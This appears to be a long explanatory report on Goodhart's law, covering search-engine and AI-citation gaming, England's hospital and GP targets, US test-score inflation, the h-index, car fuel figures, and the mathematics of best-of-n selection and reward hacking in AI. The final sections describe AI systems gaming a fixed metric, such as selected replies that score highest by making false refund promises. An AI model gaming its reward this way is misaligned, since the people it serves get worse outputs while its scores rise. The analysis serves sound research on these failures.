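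Reviews are a good place to look for gaming because many contain affiliate links, which earn the site a commission when a reader clicks through or buys. A site can collect this whether or not it has tested anything. Bevendorff and colleagues counted these links and measured each page's length, headings, readability and word repetition. Two of the researchers also sorted the most frequent sites by hand into classes ranging from genuine product testers to spam. They agreed on about three-quarters of the labels, and most disagreements were over sites that mass-produce superficial reviews.

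| Engine | Result pages with affiliate links | Spam among the most frequent sites |
|---|---|---|
| Google, through Startpage | 29% | 9% |
| Bing | 42% | 23% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 31% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 3% |

These figures are all below half, although the paper's abstract says that a majority of search results use affiliate marketing. Only 2.35% of pages in ChatNoir's whole collection had affiliate links, but that is a less useful comparison because most web pages have nothing to do with shopping.

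Pages nearer the top had more affiliate links on average, with a correlation of 0.99 in absolute value. This overstates how strong the relationship is for individual pages, because Bevendorff and colleagues averaged all the pages at each of the 20 ranks before calculating it, which removes nearly all the variation between individual pages. They say that the number of affiliate links on a page cannot predict where it will rank. Higher-ranked pages were also longer, easier to read and somewhat more repetitive.

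After Google changed its ranking in August and September 2022, several spam sites vanished from its results, and the number of affiliate links on the pages with the most of them dropped sharply. Pages with many affiliate links then slowly returned, until the number dropped again after changes in February and April 2023. Bing's figure started much higher and fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023, though it isn't clear whether Bing did this deliberately or benefited from Google's changes. Bevendorff and colleagues conclude that spammers and search engines alternately gain the advantage, and that Google's results had improved somewhat on affiliate spam by the end of the year-long study.

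The researchers are more pessimistic about text quality, because pages in all three engines became steadily more repetitive. They measured repetition by dividing the number of different words on a page by the total number of words. A longer text nearly always repeats more of its words, so a falling ratio may only mean that pages were getting longer. They also treat easy reading as a possible sign of mass production, although a buyer in a hurry might prefer it. Affiliate links don't prove that a review is bad either, since Wirecutter, which the study counts as a genuine tester, also earns money from them.

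By 2022, people had been optimising pages for more than 20 years. The study has no data from before they started, so it can't show whether product reviews first got better and then worse. The comparison with ChatNoir doesn't fill this gap, because ChatNoir also has a smaller collection and a simpler ranking method, and it found fewer reviews of any kind. Bevendorff and colleagues list these among the possible explanations for the difference. They also cite an earlier user study of medical websites, in which people saw less expertise in the more heavily optimised pages. That study measures quality more directly, but it compares different sites and doesn't follow any site as its owners optimise it.

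In a Fortune article by Confino (2024), *It's the worst quality results on Google I've seen*, a Google spokesperson said that the study "looked narrowly at product review content" and did not reflect the billions of searches people make every day. This objection is partly fair, because commissions give review sites an unusually strong reason to game rankings, so the results probably overstate the problem for searches about, say, grammar or bus times. The spokesperson also pointed out that Google had done better than its rivals in the study and had improved over the year. They said third-party measurements of other kinds of query had found Google's results to be much better than the rest, but the article does not identify those measurements.

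### New signals and machine-written pages

Between May and November 2023, Google gave more weight to content written by users, such as forum posts. An answer from someone who has repaired the same car is often better than a professional article, and until then few spammers had a reason to write one. Lily Ray, an SEO executive interviewed by Confino, said spammers soon began placing links on Reddit, LinkedIn and anywhere else with a forum. She also described "SEO parasites", who rent space on a trusted publisher's site so their pages benefit from its reputation. Ray called the search results the worst of her 14-year career. This is one person's impression, but it shows how quickly a signal can lose value once people know it affects ranking.

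Language models have since made pages much cheaper to produce. Content farms once had to pay a writer for each article, which limited how many obscure searches were worth targeting. Now that writing costs almost nothing, a page that earns a few pence a year can be profitable. In 2023, Bevendorff and colleagues already found it difficult to separate harmless content from spam, and they expected generative AI to make this harder.

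In March 2024, Google changed its spam policies to prohibit publishing large numbers of pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or machines wrote them. The new rules also prohibit using a trusted site's reputation to raise the ranking of unrelated material, and buying expired web addresses to exploit their former owners' reputation. A policy based on who wrote a page would have penalised a shop that uses a language model to correct its spelling and allowed content farms that employ people, though it would have been simpler to state.

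*A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) cites research showing that ranking systems that are language models favour text written by language models. A site owner may therefore be able to raise a page's ranking by having a model rephrase it, without adding any information.

### Optimising pages for AI answers

Many searchers now read an answer that an AI system has composed from several pages, with citations to some of them. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) quotes an analysis of 68,879 Google searches, in which 1% of users clicked on a cited source when an AI summary appeared, compared with 15% who clicked on an ordinary result when there was no summary. The few visitors who arrive through a citation are unusually valuable, so site owners now want to be cited as well as ranked. Working to get cited is called generative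 engine optimisation, or GEO.

Some GEO could help readers as early SEO did. A page that states its main facts clearly is easier for both a person and an AI system to use. Other methods help only if the page's owner is honest. Adding a true statistic improves a page, but a system that rewards statistics without checking them will reward an invented one just as much. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026), which presents a method for making pages more visible, warns that people could misuse such techniques by fabricating citations or adding unsupported claims. Its instructions to the rewriting model forbid invented quotations, sources and numbers.

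It is less clear how well GEO works. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) cites a recent benchmark in which most GEO methods were ineffective or harmful, while conventional SEO still worked. It also cites audits in which AI engines strongly preferred independent sources to a company's own pages. That preference is sensible as long as the sources really are independent, but it gives companies a reason to pay for favourable mentions on those sites, much as PageRank gave them a reason to pay for links.

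A high citation count is weak evidence that the person asking got a good answer. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) therefore measures a page's visibility separately from the quality of the answer. Visibility depends on how much of the answer draws on the page and how early that material appears. A language model scores the answer on criteria such as relevance, clarity and whether it contradicts known key points, so the scores may reflect some of the same biases as the system that wrote the answer.

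*GEO-Flag* (2026) presents a detector for optimised pages. Its test set contains 3,200 pieces of web content built around 400 queries and covers eight families of optimisation methods. The resulting detector can be run on the pages that Google and Gemini, Google's AI system, return for 1,000 real queries. Detection shows only that someone has optimised a page. *GEO-Flag* warns that optimised pages might displace more reliable ones, but whether they do depends on what they say and which pages they replace.

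### What has been measured and what is inferred

The evidence for the early gains is mostly reasoning. Site owners who chased rankings plausibly made their pages faster and easier to find, and Google says they did, but it gives no before-and-after figures. The measured gain comes from the experiment with student texts, where replacing one sentence to raise the ranking also raised the share of relevant texts by about 16 percentage points. Those texts were at most 150 words long, and the same program produced no such gain in the live contests.

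Researchers have measured a good deal of behaviour in the later stage, but they have less evidence on quality. Losing authors copied winners, affiliate links were more common near the top of the results, and spam fell after ranking changes and then gradually returned. Annotators saw quality fall when the program built by Goren and colleagues kept editing. They also saw relevance fall in the 2017 contests, though a change in the rules makes that result harder to interpret. On the live web, Bevendorff and colleagues inferred lower quality from repetitive wording and from the kinds of site that ranked well.

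The full curve, in which the same pages get better and then worse as their owners try to rank higher, is therefore inferred from separate pieces of evidence. To measure it, researchers would have to start with neglected sites and ask readers to judge them at each stage of optimisation.

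## Schools, hospitals, research and cars under measured targets

In hospitals, schools and car testing, unlike on the live web, researchers have often been able to compare the official measure with a second one, usually collected for another purpose. Examples include patient surveys, death records, pupils' scores on other tests, and drivers' records of how much fuel they buy.

### England's four-hour emergency target

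In 2000, the British government promised shorter waits throughout the National Health Service (NHS). For emergency departments in England, the promise became a rule that staff must admit, discharge or transfer patients within four hours of arrival. The government also began publishing star ratings for NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and ambulance services. The ratings covered about 50 targets, and managers who did badly on the key ones risked losing their jobs.

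In official figures, the share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in April to June 2004, even though more people were using the departments (Bevan and Hood, *What's Measured Is What Matters*, 2006).

Patients reported longer waits than hospitals did. In 2002/03, 139 of the 158 hospital trusts officially got at least 90% of patients through within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they had got through that quickly. Two years later the official figure was 96% and the patients' figure was 77%. Patients may misjudge their waits, but if their error stayed about the same from year to year, it would not explain the rise of 8 percentage points. Waits probably did get shorter, though not as short as the hospitals reported.

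Bevan and Hood also collected evidence of gaming. Some hospitals kept patients outside in ambulances until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of letting them in, which left those ambulances unable to answer other calls. A separate target gave hospitals 12 hours to find a bed for an emergency patient who needed one, and some met it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

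Doctors told the British Medical Association that hospitals had brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring performance. Bevan and Hood count both as gaming. But extra staff do see patients sooner, so under the definitions used here this is an improvement that stops when the measuring stops. Cancelling operations shortened some patients' waits by making others wait longer.

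### Bunching just before a limit

Without a time limit, the number of patients leaving would change smoothly from one minute to the next. With a four-hour limit, far more patients leave in the last few minutes before it than in the first few minutes after it. This pattern, called bunching, is a common sign of gaming, because medical need alone would not lead so many patients to leave just before the limit.

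Bunching alone shows only that staff respond to the limit. A clerk may have altered the recorded time, which does nothing for the patient, or a manager may have sent the patient to a ward just to meet the limit. But a doctor may also have made a decision an hour sooner, which may help the patient a lot.

Ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Before the star ratings, some trusts managed only 40%. By the end of the first year in which the target counted towards the ratings, even the worst managed nearly 70%. But inspectors found that a third of trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. The number of responses in an accurate record falls unevenly as the minutes pass, but in the corrected records it jumped at eight minutes, which strongly suggests that somebody had reclassified responses that took between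 eight and nine.

The definition of an emergency was also loose. Some trusts classed fewer than 10% of their calls as life-threatening and others more than 50%, so two trusts with the same score might have been doing quite different work.

Emergency departments appear to have altered far fewer records. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, looked at the last digit of each recorded wait. If the records were accurate, each digit from 0 to 9 should appear about equally often, whereas a clerk who kept changing 243 minutes to 239 would produce too many nines. They estimated that hospitals had miscoded less than 1% of records. Near misses also suggest that cheating was not easy. In 2011/12, 23% of hospitals missed the year's target by less than two percentage points, even though a hospital that missed its target in a given week paid a fine of $300 for every late patient,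 about twice what it received on average for treating one.

### Whether the shorter waits helped patients

Most of the waits seem to have been real, so the next question is how hurrying affected the patients. The government introduced the target everywhere at once, and no systematic records of individual waits survive from before it. Gruber and colleagues therefore used the bunching to estimate what would have happened without the limit. They had records of 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013, along with the date of death of every patient who had died by March 2014.

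They counted the visits that ended in each ten-minute band, left out the bands between 180 and 400 minutes, and fitted a smooth curve through the rest. The curve estimates how many patients would have left in each omitted band without the four-hour limit. They chose the upper end of the omitted range so that the number of extra patients leaving before the limit matched the number missing after it.

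The comparison suggests that the limit shortened waits by 21 minutes on average for patients in that range. Those whom staff moved from after the limit to before it left 59 minutes sooner.

Comparing death rates is harder. Patients who stay a long time tend to be sicker, so moving some of them forward raises the death rate just before four hours even if their care is exactly the same. Gruber and colleagues allowed for this by working out the rate that the mixture of patients would produce by itself:

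expected rate = p × (rate for patients who would have left in time anyway) + (1 − p) × (rate for patients moved forward)

Here p is the share who would have left in time anyway, and both rates are estimates of what would have happened without the limit. The effect of the target is the observed rate minus the expected rate. In an invented example, 60% of patients would have left in time and 2.5% of them would have died, while 3.5% of the other 40% would have died. The expected rate is 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 2.9%. If 2.5% of the whole group die, the estimated effect is a fall of 0.4 percentage points.

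The real fall was also about 0.4 points, or 14% of expected deaths within 30 days of the visit. The published version by Gruber and colleagues (2023) reports the same percentage. After a year the fall was only about 3% of expected deaths, mostly because many more patients die over a year than a month, and the effect shrank much less in percentage points. The IFS's *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, a summary by the research institute where two of the three economists worked, puts the one-year fall at 0.3 points, from 9% to 8.7%, and estimates about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13.

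Doctors did distort some decisions to meet the target. The share of patients they admitted rose by 4.6 percentage points, or about an eighth. But patients as a group had no more procedures on the wards and spent no longer there, so the extra admissions seem to have been mainly a way of ending the measured wait. The government still paid hospitals for each one, and total spending on the affected patients rose by about 5%.

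So the target produced both gaming and improvement, presumably sometimes for the same patient, who got a diagnosis sooner but also spent an unnecessary night on a ward. To see whether the shorter waits or the extra admissions had saved lives, Gruber and colleagues compared patients with different conditions, and crowded days with quiet ones. The target shortened waits most for patients with the most dangerous conditions, and their death rates fell most, but their admissions did not rise more than other patients'. When wards were crowded, the target produced fewer extra admissions than on quiet days, but waits and deaths fell by about as much. Both comparisons suggest that the shorter waits saved lives.

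One of the estimate's two main assumptions is that the limit changed nothing for patients who would have left within three hours. If doctors had neglected them to rush the others, the fitted curve would be wrong. Gruber and colleagues checked whether new arrivals waited longer when many earlier patients were close to four hours. Waits jumped for new arrivals likely to need more than three hours, but not for those likely to leave sooner.

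The other assumption is that the patients staff hurried were typical of those who would have stayed past the limit. They were similar in age and equally likely to have come by ambulance, but had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the target look less helpful than it was. Staff also had little chance to choose whom to hurry, because in a typical hour only three or four patients in a department were approaching the limit, with about as many doctors on duty.

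The study covers only emergency visits, so it can't count harm to people who never reached the department, such as someone waiting at home for an ambulance stuck in a queue outside the hospital. It also covers only two years, 2011–13, long after the target began. It shows that the target was still doing good on balance then, but not whether it had done more good earlier.

Outside emergency care, one large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which did not count towards the target. Its incident forms showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and Bevan and Hood report that this is probably an underestimate. The effort model predicts this neglect of unmeasured work, and the waiting-time figures did not show it. A trust's star rating was also a poor guide to its clinical care, since a study that Bevan and Hood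 cite found no relationship between star ratings and the quality of adult intensive care.

### Payments to family doctors

In 2004, the UK began linking up to a quarter of family doctors' income to a list of indicators called the Quality and Outcomes Framework. A practice earned points according to the share of its patients who received certain care, such as a blood pressure check or a recommended drug. Doctors could exclude patients they thought an indicator didn't suit. The framework had 76 clinical indicators and another 70 for organisation and patients' experience, partly to stop doctors concentrating on too few things.

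Care was already improving before England's pay-for-performance scheme began, so comparing only 2003 with 2005 would give the scheme too much credit. Campbell, Reeves and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Pay for Performance on the Quality of Primary Care in England*, followed 42 practices from 1998 to 2007. They used medical records to score care for asthma, diabetes and heart disease, including aspects the scheme did not pay for. When the payments began, improvement sped up for asthma and diabetes but not for heart disease. By 2007 it had slowed for all three, returning to the pre-scheme rate for asthma and diabetes and falling below that rate for heart disease. The quality of unpaid aspects of care for asthma and heart disease had declined. Patients also became less likely to see the same doctor each time, and this did not recover.

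Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011) ran a larger study, *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, using the records of 653,500 patients at 148 practices. They compared 23 activities that earned points with 19 that did not. For each activity, they projected the 2000–01 to 2002–03 trend forward and checked whether later care was above or below it.

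In the first year of payments, 22 of the 23 paid activities were above their old trend, by 1 to 38 percentage points. The four largest jumps were all in recording whether patients smoked, which was among the quickest tasks on the list. After that year the paid activities almost stopped improving. By the third year, 14 were still above their old trend, but six had dropped below it.

| | First year of payments | Third year of payments |
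|---|---|---|
| Paid activities (23) | 22 above trend | 14 above trend, 6 below |
| Unpaid measurements, such as blood tests (9) | 2 above, 1 below | 1 above, 7 below |
| Unpaid prescribing (10) | 2 above, 3 below | 1 above, 4 below |

Doran and colleagues found that both kinds of unpaid care improved between the first year and the third, so the last two rows show a lag behind the old trend rather than a fall in quality. For the measurements, the shortfall was 5.6%. Whether the scheme caused the lag depends on whether the old trend would have continued without it. Doran and colleagues could not check this against an untreated group, because every practice in the country joined at the same time. The two studies partly disagree about unpaid care, since Doran and colleagues found slower progress across a wide list of conditions, while the other study found a decline for two.

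Records can improve without health improving, so death rates are a stricter test. *Long-term evidence for the effect of pay-for-performance in primary care on mortality in the UK* (Ryan, Krinsky and colleagues, 2016) compared UK death rates with those of other rich countries and found no significant reduction in deaths from the conditions the scheme covered. Many other things affect national death rates, so they are an imprecise measure of the scheme's effect, but they don't suggest a benefit as large as the first-year jump in the indicators.

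### What happened when the payments stopped

In 2014, the NHS in England stopped paying practices for 12 indicators and kept the payments for others. If doctors had only been ticking boxes, this should have reduced the number of boxes ticked without changing the care patients received. Minchin, Roland and colleagues (2018) followed 2,819 practices with more than 20 million patients in *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives*. All 12 indicators fell in the first year, while the six comparison indicators hardly changed.

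The size of the fall depended on how the information got into the records. Recorded lifestyle advice to patients with high blood pressure fell by 62 percentage points, though doctors may well have gone on giving much of that advice without writing it down. Laboratory results enter the record automatically, and thyroid tests for patients with an underactive thyroid fell by 12 points. According to a University of Dundee announcement of the study, some of the decline may be a change in record-keeping, but the drop in laboratory tests suggests that patients' care changed too.

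Scotland went further and abolished the whole scheme in 2016. It kept collecting some of the data for three years, which researchers used to compare 16 indicators in Scotland and England (Medical Xpress, 2023). Scotland had fallen behind on 12 of them after one year and on 10 after three. The losses included blood pressure control, which matters more to a patient than a note about smoking.

These results make the plateau after 2005 look less like failure. Doctors had reached a higher level of care in the first year, and the payments were helping to keep them there. The flat trend alone could suggest that the money no longer had any effect.

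### State tests and national tests

*Score inflation* is the part of a rise in test scores that does not reflect greater knowledge of the subject. Researchers in the United States estimate it by comparing results on state tests, which can decide a school's future, with results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which is given to a sample of pupils and has no consequences for their schools.

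Texas was the best-known case in the 1990s, when its rapid gains on the state test attracted national attention. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) found much smaller gains on the national test. Fourth-grade pupils (about age ten) improved in reading only about as much as pupils across the country. On the state test, black and Hispanic pupils were rapidly catching up with white pupils, but on the national test the gap had grown slightly.

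Texas had also made some real progress, though less than the state scores indicated. Its fourth-graders gained significantly more in mathematics on the national test than pupils elsewhere did.

In 1996, Chicago's school district began holding back pupils with low scores and putting low-scoring schools on probation. Jacob (2005), in *Accountability, incentives and behavior*, found that reading and mathematics scores on the district's test rose sharply afterwards, relative to earlier trends and to other large Midwestern cities. Younger pupils did not improve similarly on a state test with lower stakes. Jacob's analysis of individual questions suggested that much of the improvement came from skills specific to the district's test and from pupils trying harder. Schools also placed more children in special education and put less effort into science and social studies.

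Students may try harder on a test that counts, which complicates the comparison. If a child guesses at the last ten questions on a test that doesn't count but works through them on one that does, the higher score will seem inflated even though it is more accurate. The two tests may also cover different parts of the subject. For both reasons, the gap between the scores is only a rough estimate of inflation.

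The No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 extended this kind of pressure to every state. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (Dee and Jacob, 2011) used states that already had similar systems as a comparison group, because the law changed less for them. By 2007, the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores on the national test by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to ahead of about 59% of it. Eighth-graders also seem to have gained in mathematics, especially those from groups with low scores. Fourth-grade reading did not improve.

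Schools had no incentive to raise scores on the national test, so these gains are hard to dismiss as inflation. More pressure on schools raised scores in mathematics but not in reading, perhaps because children learn mathematics mostly at school but pick up much of their reading at home.

### Citations and scientific awards

Universities and funders often judge researchers by the *h-index*. A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation* (Koltun and Hafner, 2021) compared researchers' h-indexes with their scientific awards, which other scientists give on their own judgement. The data covered four fields and hundreds of millions of citations. Koltun and Hafner found that researchers with a high h-index used to be considerably more likely to hold awards, but that this correlation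 had declined substantially.

Koltun and Hafner associate the decline with changes in authorship. Papers now have more authors, sometimes hundreds, and each gets full credit for every citation. When Koltun and Hafner divided the credit among the authors, the resulting index was a better guide to awards. Some scientists may add their names to papers they contributed little to, but a particle accelerator needs hundreds of people, so the index can lose its meaning without anyone gaming it.

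The weaker correlation means that the h-index is now less useful for identifying the scientists their colleagues most admire, not that science has become worse. Awards are an imperfect measure too, since committees have their favourites and often honour work from decades earlier.

### Official and real fuel use

European car makers have to reduce the average carbon dioxide emissions of the cars they sell, which depend directly on how much fuel the cars burn. Until 2017, the official figures for emissions and fuel use came from a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle. *From Laboratory to Road* (International Council on Clean Transportation, 2019) compared official figures with fuel records from drivers, leasing companies and magazines. Real fuel use was about 8% above the official figure in 2001 and 39% above it in 2017.

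Cars did become more efficient. The official average for a new car fell from about 170 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre in 2001 to about 119 in 2017, or 30%. Adding each year's gap between official and on-road emissions gives roughly 184 grams in 2001 and 165 in 2017, a fall of 10%. This is only approximate because the fuel records don't cover every country, but it suggests that drivers got about a third of the promised saving.

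Part of the gap came from how manufacturers ran the test, for example by starting it with a fully charged battery. Another part came from features the test left out, such as air conditioning, which would have widened the gap as more cars had them.

The European Union began replacing the test with a more realistic one in 2017, and later required new cars to carry a device that records their fuel use. A European Commission report on the first of these data (2024) found that petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 used about 20% more fuel on the road than in the new test. Plug-in hybrids, which have both a battery and an engine, emitted 3.5 times the official figure on the road, because their owners charged them and drove on electricity much less than the test assumes. Transport & Environment, a campaign group, calculated in 2025 that plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted nearly five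 times the official figure.

The new test reduced the gap for ordinary cars, but the gap then grew. In *On the way to 'real-world' CO₂ values?* (2024), the International Council on Clean Transportation used drivers' records from Germany and found that real emissions were about 8% above the new official figure in 2018 and 14% above it in 2022.

### Turning points and divergence

None of these cases shows overall quality rising and then falling as pressure on the metric increased. The closest is the study by Campbell and colleagues, in which the asthma and heart disease care that earned no payments declined after the payments began. But this was only part of the doctors' work, and Doran and colleagues found a lag rather than a decline. In the other cases, the metric and the second measure diverged while quality kept rising, stalled, or was measured too few times to show a trend. The best evidence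 is that patients were better off in the emergency departments, which drew the loudest complaints about gaming.

| Metric | Second measure | What happened to quality | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency patients leaving within four hours | Patient surveys; deaths | Reported waits got shorter; target reduced deaths in 2011–13 | Real gain with some gaming; no turning point shown |
| Paid indicators in general practice | Unpaid care; deaths | Paid care jumped, then levelled off; unpaid care lagged or declined; no clear effect on deaths | Divergence; possible turning point in some unpaid care |
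| Texas state test | National test | Extra gain in fourth-grade mathematics; ordinary gain in reading | Divergence |
| Chicago district test | Lower-stakes state test | No matching gain for younger pupils | Divergence |
| State tests under No Child Left Behind | National test | Mathematics improved; fourth-grade reading did not | Real gain in one subject; no turning point shown |
| h-index | Scientific awards | Not measured; the index became a poorer guide to awards | Divergence |
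| Official fuel use of new cars, 2001–2017 | Drivers' fuel records | Improved about a third as much as the official figure | Divergence |

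## Predicting the curve when a fixed metric is optimised harder

Hospital staff, teachers and website owners change what they do when a metric starts to matter, and the people who run the metric often change it in response. AI developers often face a simpler case, in which a program generates candidates, scores them with a fixed metric, and keeps the high scorers or trains on them. Because the metric never changes, one can work out mathematically which curves quality can follow as the metric is optimised harder.

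### Best-of-n and KL divergence

The simplest procedure of this kind is *best-of-n*, which draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest metric score. For example, a company could have a language model write ten replies to a customer, score them with a second model and send only the one that scores highest. Selection doesn't change the model that writes the replies, so n alone sets the optimisation pressure, and there is no selection when n is 1.

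Only the order of the scores matters, so we can replace each score with its percentile, written as a number from 0 to 1. A candidate at 0.90 scores higher than 90% of what the system produces. The chance that all n candidates fall below percentile u is uⁿ, so the chance that the winner comes from the top 1% is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is 1% for one candidate, about 10% for ten and 63% for a hundred. The winner's average percentile is n/(n + 1), or 0.50, 0.91 and 0.99 for the same values of n. Going from ten candidates to a hundred raises the average percentile by only 0.08, but it makes a winner from the top 1% more than six times as likely.

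*KL divergence* measures how far optimisation has moved a system's outputs from where they started:

KL = sum over all outputs of: new probability × ln(new probability / old probability)

If a system used to write polite and curt replies equally often and now writes polite ones 90% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If nothing has changed, it is 0. Training also moves a system's outputs, so researchers can use KL divergence to compare training with selection. For best-of-n, Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, cites a proof that it is at most

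ln n − (n − 1)/n

and it equals this when candidates never tie. That gives 1.4 for ten candidates, 3.6 for a hundred and 5.9 for a thousand.

KL divergence measures how far the distribution of outputs has moved, but not whether the move was harmful. In Wahi's example, three outputs are equally likely and all worthless, but the metric scores one of them at 1 and the others at 0, so it overestimates quality by 0.33 on average. Raising the probability of one of the correctly scored outputs to 70% produces a KL divergence of 0.28 and cuts the overestimate to 0.15. Raising the probability of the overrated output to 40% produces a KL divergence of only 0.013 but increases the overestimate to 0.40.

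### Four possible shapes

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that, as selection gets stronger, expected quality either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. The curve can therefore have four shapes: rising, falling, rising then falling, or falling then rising.

| Shape | How quality could vary with the metric |
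|---|---|
| Steady gain | Higher-scoring candidates are always better |
| Rise, then fall | Higher-scoring candidates are better, except at the very top |
| Fall, then rise | High scorers are mostly poor, but the very highest are excellent |
| Immediate decline | Higher-scoring candidates are always worse |

The theorem requires quality to have upper and lower limits. It also requires that, when selection strength increases slightly, the percentage change in each output's probability increases with its score. Best-of-n meets the second condition. So does an idealised form of training that multiplies each output's original probability by e^(λ × score), rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, and raises λ to apply more pressure. Real training only approximates this, so the theorem is a less reliable guide to it.

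The theorem as stated is too broad because it covers every bounded kind of quality. Suppose quality equals the metric percentile, except that candidates between the 90th and 99th percentiles are worth nothing. Expected quality then changes direction twice as the number of candidates grows. It rises from 0.41 with one candidate to 0.52 with three, then falls to 0.28 with 23 as more of the winners come from the worthless band. It climbs back to 0.63 with a hundred because most winners then come from the top 1%.

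*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a version that avoids the problem. If we plot average quality against metric percentile, the best-of-n curve can have no more turns than that plot. If the plot has a single peak, the curve has at most one, so Khalaf and colleagues' conclusion holds whenever the plot turns no more than once. Khalaf and colleagues use the single turn in HedgeTune, a method that searches for the best n.

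Adding a second candidate raises expected quality exactly when quality and metric percentile are positively correlated across all candidates. When n is very large, only the quality of the highest scorers matters. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) finds the same four curve shapes for questions with right and wrong answers. The second candidate helps if a right answer usually outscores a wrong one, but with enough candidates the winner is whichever kind of answer produces the more extreme high scores.

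Optimising an imperfect metric harder does not always lower quality. As Wahi points out, a metric that overstates every candidate's quality by the same amount still ranks them correctly. Wahi also scores the same five outputs with two faulty metrics. One overrates two rare, poor outputs, and expected quality rises from 0.31 with one candidate to about 0.68 with eight before falling towards 0.10. The other gives its highest score to a worthless output that the system produces half the time, so expected quality falls to 0.18 with two candidates and continues towards zero.

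### A metric with 1% exploits

Suppose quality equals the metric percentile for 99% of candidates, but the 1% that score highest are exploits with a quality of 0. In the customer example, an exploit could be a warm, detailed reply that promises a refund the company doesn't offer.

To find expected quality, we multiply the quality at each percentile by the chance that the winner comes from there, and add up the results over the bottom 99%. This gives

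expected quality = n/(n + 1) × 0.99^(n + 1)

The first part is the winner's average percentile and rises with n. The second shrinks as exploits win more often.

| Candidates (n) | Mean metric percentile | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.490 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.720 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.814 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.814 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.587 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.359 |

Quality peaks at nine and ten candidates, which are exactly tied. With 69 or more candidates, selection gives worse results than sending a random reply, though the metric is still rising.

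The metric in this example would pass most ordinary checks. Its percentile has a correlation of 0.94 with quality across all candidates, because the exploits are too rare to affect the average much. Gui and colleagues criticise the usual tests for reward models (the models that score outputs in AI training and selection) for the same reason. Those tests average over the whole range of scores, while best-of-n with a large n depends almost entirely on the highest scores.

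If exploits make up a share s of candidates instead of 1%, quality peaks at about n = 1/√s candidates. When a developer makes exploits a hundred times rarer, cutting them from 1% of candidates to 0.01%, the peak moves only ten times further out, from about 10 candidates to about 100. Quality at the peak rises from 0.81 to 0.98.

### Running into the limits of what is possible

Best-of-n chooses among outputs the system already produces, whereas training can change what the system does. Karwowski and colleagues use geometry to explain why training can help at first and then do harm.

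The study uses reinforcement learning in small artificial worlds, where a program moves from state to state by choosing actions. Each strategy is described by how often it takes each action in each state. These frequencies are coordinates, so every strategy is a point, and all the possible strategies fill a flat-sided solid called a polytope. The metric and quality are both weighted sums of these coordinates. Each therefore rises fastest in one fixed direction, and the angle between the two directions shows how closely the metric and quality agree.

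From a point inside the polytope, moving straight in the metric's direction raises the metric fastest. If the angle between the metric and quality is less than 90 degrees, this raises quality too. Eventually the path reaches a side of the polytope, where continuing straight would require an impossible strategy. The program can still raise the metric by moving along the side, but doing so may lower quality.

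A two-dimensional example shows both outcomes. It is based on the old story of Soviet factories judged on the number of nails they made, which Wentworth also uses in the essay *Constructing Goodhart*. Let x be the number of nails and y their size, in convenient units. The metric is x, and quality is x + y. The factory's machines and steel limit it to combinations where x + 2y and 2x + y are both at most 12. The factory starts with x = 1 and y = 5.

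| Stage | Number of nails (metric) | Size | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Reaches the limit x + 2y = 12 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Reaches the limit 2x + y = 12 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Largest possible number of nails | 6 | 0 | 6 |

At first the factory makes more nails of the same size. Once x + 2y reaches 12, each extra unit of nails reduces size by half a unit, so quality still rises. After 2x + y reaches 12, each extra unit of nails reduces size by two units, and quality falls.

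Karwowski and colleagues show that moving along a side can lower quality only if the metric's angle to quality is larger than its angle to the perpendicular of that side. In the nail example, the metric and quality are 45 degrees apart. The perpendicular to the limit x + 2y = 12 is 63 degrees from the metric, so moving along that limit can't lower quality. For 2x + y = 12, the angle is 27 degrees, and quality falls. A metric that points in nearly the same direction as quality is therefore less likely to cause a fall.

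By this test, optimising harder also brings more risk. Each time the path reaches a new side, it changes direction, and moving the same distance then raises the metric by less. The later directions are closer to a right angle with the metric, which leaves more room for them to lower quality.

Wentworth describes the same limits in terms of trade-offs. A well-run factory, like the website whose faults a previous owner had already fixed, has no easy gains left. It is *Pareto optimal*, meaning it can't improve anything without making something else worse. A target for the number of nails may still help if the factory has been making a few needlessly perfect ones, but if it keeps chasing the target, it will eventually make too many tiny nails.

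### How often a fall occurred in simulated worlds

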